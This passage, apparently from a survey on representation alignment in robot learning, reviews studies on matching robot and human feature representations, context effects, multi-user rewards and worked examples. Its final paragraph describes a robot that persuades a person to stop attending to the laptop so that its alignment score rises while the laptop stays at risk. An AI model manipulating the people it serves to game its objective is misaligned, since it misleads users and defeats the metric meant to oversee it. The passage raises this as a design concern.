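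Counterfactuals are better at exposing irrelevant features than missing ones. If the robot ignores laptops, no change to the laptop will make it take the detour the user demonstrated, so the search for a counterfactual may find nothing. A simpler test could use the same editing software to put a laptop under the robot's planned path and check whether the path changes. For a vision-language-action model (VLA), this is more direct than a linear probe, which can detect a stalled run but can't show whether the laptop affects the movement. The test would still miss any object that nobody thought to put in the robot's way.

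## Is a person's representation the right target?

Every method so far treats a difference between φ_R and φ_H as a fault in the robot. But people disagree with one another and overlook things, and a robot may do some jobs better with a representation unlike anyone's. The case for matching people's representations is stronger when the robot has to learn what they want than when it has to work out how to do it.

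### Does matching people improve performance?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image-recognition models with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They scored each model by how closely its measures of similarity between pictures matched the human judgements, then tested how well it learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples per category. The most human-like models did best, but the least human-like ones did better than those in between.

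The two researchers had predicted this U shape from a simple model of teaching. A teacher describes a new object through comparisons, such as "it is more like a cup than a bowl". If the student's representation disagrees with the teacher's on a share ε of comparisons, each answer carries

C(ε) = 1 + ε·log₂ ε + (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly matched one, and with 30%, about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers are worthless. Beyond that they become useful again, because a student known to disagree 90% of the time can simply reverse every answer.

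The experiment fits this theory only loosely. In the theory, the worst case is 50% disagreement, but the test for a U shape measured each model's distance from the average model. One family of models, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned new categories well, so part of the U shape may come from particular model designs.

The same pattern appeared with unusual pictures. The table shows accuracy for groups of five models, chosen using one of the study's three alignment measures.

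| Pictures | Most human-like | Nearest the average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps are large, but they are between extreme groups. Across all 491 models, after controlling for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlation between accuracy on these pictures and distance from average alignment was only 0.15 to 0.24. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned a category from one example. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment. So a robot that groups everyday photographs as people do may still group paths past a laptop quite differently from people.

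### Learning what people value

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied how to learn what people want without doing too much harm while learning, a problem closer to a home robot's. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate them. A simple learner then chose actions one at a time and received scores based on the ratings. Its representation was a fixed table of how similar each pair of actions was, taken from one of 20 language models. Learners with more human-like tables earned higher scores, chose fewer actions that people disapproved of, and did better on 25 actions they had never tried.

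The learner predicts the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. Suppose someone gives −1 to carrying coffee over a laptop and −1 to carrying it over a tablet. On a scale where 1 means identical, they consider the laptop and the tablet 0.5 alike, and a phone 0.6 like each of them. The method then predicts a score for the phone of

0.6 × (−1 − 1) / (1 + 0.5) = −0.8

If the robot's table puts the phone's similarity to the laptop and to the tablet at 0.15, it predicts −0.2 and has little reason to avoid the phone. If the table is right about the phone but puts the similarity between the laptop and the tablet at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the prediction is −1.14, a smaller error. Wynn and colleagues also found, in both their theory and their data, that mistakes about how new cases relate to taught ones do more damage than mistakes about how the taught ones relate to each other.

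In experiments on ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness, a more human-like table significantly helped the learner with new actions for every kind except difficulty. This may be because what is difficult varies so much from person to person. Human-like similarities were also not the best choice in a control test that rewarded the learner for the number of characters in each description. In simulations, a badly corrupted table was worse than no table.

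### What newer studies add

Both 2023 studies compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides their likeness to people. Some newer work instead makes a model more human-like, which gives better evidence about cause and effect. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), nine vision models retrained to reflect human similarity judgements predicted people's choices better than the originals did (57.9% against 48.0%). This shows that the retraining worked, but not that it made the models better at anything else.

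*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) used human judgements to train models that handle both images and text. The training raised scores on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, but slightly lowered them on the more general MMBench, at every model size. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises earlier attempts, which also had mixed results. Crude adjustments towards human judgements harmed performance on other tasks, while a more careful one preserved or slightly improved it. Another kind of retraining helped models count objects and find particular items in pictures.

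*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that vision models that generalise better also resemble human brain activity more closely. This positive association needn't contradict the U-shaped relationship that Sucholutsky and Griffiths found in 2023, because they looked for it after removing the effect of ordinary accuracy.

People might want a robot's representation to be human-like so that they can understand the robot, even if this doesn't improve its performance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance across six vision models, though a real correlation could easily go undetected in so small a sample. A designer who wants an interpretable robot probably can't get one just by choosing the most capable model.

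All of this evidence comes from models that process pictures or text. It gives decent support for matching people's representations when the task is to learn their judgements, but little reason to expect that doing so would make a robot more skilled in general.

### Features that the researchers chose

In experiments, robots with better-aligned representations usually learn better rewards, which seems to offer more direct support. But the researchers typically choose a few features, write the person's reward as a weighted sum of them, and score the robot against that reward, so recovering the features is very likely to help.

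Studies with real participants have a milder version of the same problem. In the user studies of SIRL, FLEX, and Merker and colleagues' method, researchers told participants which features or goals mattered, so the results provide little evidence about whether people judge a task by a short, stable list of features when nobody tells them what matters.

Bobu and colleagues suggest a follow-up to SIRL with much less guidance, ideally once people have robots they are familiar with and a range of everyday tasks in mind. Such a study would have no known φ_H to compare with, but it could still test whether a representation fitted to someone's answers predicts their answers about a different task a month later. Repeating some questions would show how accurate any representation's predictions could be. If people give the same answer to a repeated two-way question 82% of the time, and are equally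 unsure about every question, even a perfect model of a person would predict only about 90% of their answers.

### Judgements that depend on context

SIRL assumes that people's features are more stable than their preferences. Bobu and colleagues give the example of someone who normally wants coffee kept away from a laptop but wants a mug holding only an espresso shot placed near it, to leave the rest of the table clear. Distance to the laptop matters in both cases, but its weight changes sign.

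People's similarity judgements can shift with context too. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. The paper's model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two pictures show vehicles. When the context was a picture of a deer, the canoe was the odd one out according to people's answers.

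To capture this, the researchers let the context picture c change how much each direction in the embedding counts:

s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ·A_c·x_j

Here x_i and x_j are the embeddings of two pictures, and a small network computes the matrix A_c from the context. Suppose an embedding has one entry for "animal" and one for "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse and cart at (0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the cart's similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer quadruples the weight of the animal entry, the embeddings stay the same, but the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 2.4 and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

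Including context improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%, even for models already retrained on human similarity judgements. However, the researchers built the odd-one-out triplets from answers to a different question. Participants saw eight pictures around a central one and chose the two most like it. Someone asked to find pictures like a deer will naturally pass over a canoe. The result therefore shows that answers depend on what people are asked to compare, but it is weaker evidence that the deer changed how they saw the cart.

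Either explanation causes trouble for a robot. A person asked which two paths are alike might pair the ones that avoid the laptop or the ones that curve to the left, depending on how they interpret the question. The mathematical definition allows for this, because φ_H depends on everything the person has observed, including the context. But the map F in ψ is the same in every state, so φ_R itself has to account for the effect of context, as with the earlier feature that mattered only when the mug was full. That is impossible if the robot can't observe the context, such as which of several identical-looking mugs is someone's favourite.

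### Whose representation?

A robot in a shared kitchen must satisfy several people. Bobu and colleagues sketched three strategies for this case, which differ in how minimal the representation is.

As an extreme case, suppose 30 people all care about tilt, and each also has two concerns that nobody else shares. The scores below measure alignment with one of these people, with λ = 0.1 and no recovery error.

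| Strategy | Dimensions in use | ψ for one person | What each person has to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of everyone's features | 61 | −6.1 | Their two concerns, plus enough examples to show that the other 58 don't matter to them |
| One representation each | 3 | −0.3 | All three features, including tilt, which the other 29 also teach |
| Union, then specialised | 3, chosen from 61 | −0.3 | Which two of the 60 concerns are theirs |

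Specialising looks like the best compromise, but the robot still has to learn which two concerns each new user has. There are 1,770 ways to choose two concerns from 60, so the user would need to answer at least 11 yes-or-no questions, even if someone had already taught the robot every feature. The union is much smaller when people's concerns overlap. If all 30 people cared about the same three features, it would have only three dimensions.

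Two people may also use the same name for different features, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found with the sharpness of utensils. The union of their features then has to include both versions. It also doesn't determine what the robot should do when one person wants the coffee carried low and another wants it carried high.

### Thirty users, a few reward functions

Training a separate policy for each person also creates a practical problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that powered exoskeletons for medical use in the United States need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating that work for each patient's policy would be a large burden. Their method, PREC, divides users into a few groups and trains one policy for each group.

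PREC first trains an encoder on everyone's recorded movements, without using their ratings, to predict how the robot's state will change at the next step. It then learns a separate reward for each group on top of this shared encoder, from movements that users have labelled good or bad. To assign users to groups, it calculates

γ_ik = ρ_k·L_ik / Σ_j ρ_j·L_ij

where L_ik is the probability that group k's reward gives to all of user i's labels, and ρ_k is the group's prior probability. Suppose a user has labelled three movements. The first group's reward gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second group's gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so with equal priors the user belongs to the first group with a probability of 81%. PREC puts each user in their most probable group, updates the rewards and repeats. Users outside a group still have a little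 influence on its reward, so that a small group doesn't overfit to a handful of labels.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking or running robots, with 30 simulated users. In the grouping test, each user labelled 50 short movements, and the researchers scored how well the groups separated users with different preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, even though that alternative had access to the true features and PREC didn't.

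They then measured how well each user's assigned policy satisfied that user, from 0 to 1. These averages cover runs with two, three and five groups:

| Simulated robot | Average user | Worst-off 30% of users | Average user, without the shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.784 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.417 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.643 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.512 |

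With three or five groups, PREC did better than both a single policy for everyone and methods that modelled each user separately, which had too few labels per person to learn from. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. But the worst-off users of the Ant robot did badly even with PREC. The grouping may not be the only cause, since some movements could be hard for any policy to learn.

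These results support sharing rewards between similar people when data are scarce. They are weaker evidence for sharing representations, because every simulated user of a given robot judged it by the same three features, such as stability and energy use, and differed only in the weights. A user who cared about a fourth feature would need the shared encoder to have captured it. An encoder trained to predict movement could easily miss a laptop that never moves, as in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues plan to extend the method to real people's preferences and physical robots.

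### When the robot knows more than the person

Matching φ_H could also make a robot discard useful knowledge. Bobu and colleagues describe one robot that can see a tool hidden from the person, and another that knows a way to use a tool that the person doesn't. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue more broadly that in fields such as protein folding, where human representations don't help, a model should align with the underlying physical laws instead.

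Suppose a robot has touch sensors that can detect a hairline crack in a mug. The person doesn't know the mug is cracked and judges the trip by tilt (x₁) and the laptop (x₂). Let x₃ be +1 for a sound mug and −1 for a cracked one. At λ = 0.1, the representation (x₁, x₂) scores −0.2 and (x₁, x₂, x₃) scores −0.3, so a robot that maximises ψ would leave the crack out of its representation.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to learn what the person cares about and also show the person what they have missed. If the person starts to take cracks into account, φ_H gains a third feature. Over the eight combinations of the three features, the representation without x₃ now scores −8.2, and the one with it still scores −0.3.

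Bobu and colleagues suggest teaching people with the same labelled scenes that a robot can use to explain its representation. This would work well for a hidden laptop, because the label "10 centimetres from the laptop" on a scene where the person sees no laptop would prompt them to look again. It wouldn't work for the crack, because the labels use only features the person already has. The robot would need a new label, such as the word "cracked", or a pair of examples in which an intact mug holds coffee and a cracked one leaks.

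### People as judges

The reply to this objection is that people remain, as Bobu and colleagues put it, the "ultimate evaluator" of what a robot does. The robot can use any information to predict whether the mug will leak, as long as it judges the leak as its owner would, because the owner decides whether a wet laptop is worse than a slow delivery. On this view, φ_H is the right target for the reward, and the robot's other components can use a different representation. The reward may also need information that the policy doesn't. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the feeding arm's reward depended on observing the food, though its policy could work without doing so.

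Copying a person's representation works best when its features describe outcomes, such as coffee on the keyboard. Many features in robot experiments are only rough guides to outcomes. For example, a robot that exactly copies a person's laptop-distance feature will also copy its mistakes, such as detouring around the laptop even when the cup is sealed.

People can also be poor judges of what they can't see. Suppose the cracked mug leaks on 5% of trips. Going straight over the laptop saves the person time worth 2 points, but a leak there loses them 100. The straight path is worse by 3 points on average, but it looks better on 95% of trips. If the robot learns from comparisons between finished trips, it will infer that the person prefers the straight path. Telling the person about the crack before they choose would give a better answer than collecting more comparisons.

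A robot that can change what people pay attention to can also change its own target. In the two-feature example, the best possible score is −0.2. If the robot persuaded the person to stop thinking about the laptop, φ_H would shrink to x₁ and the best score would rise to −0.1, even though the laptop would be in just as much danger. Nothing in ψ distinguishes this from honest teaching, because the formula takes φ_H as given. A designer would have to check separately that what the robot teaches is true, for example by testing whether mugs it calls cracked leak more often.
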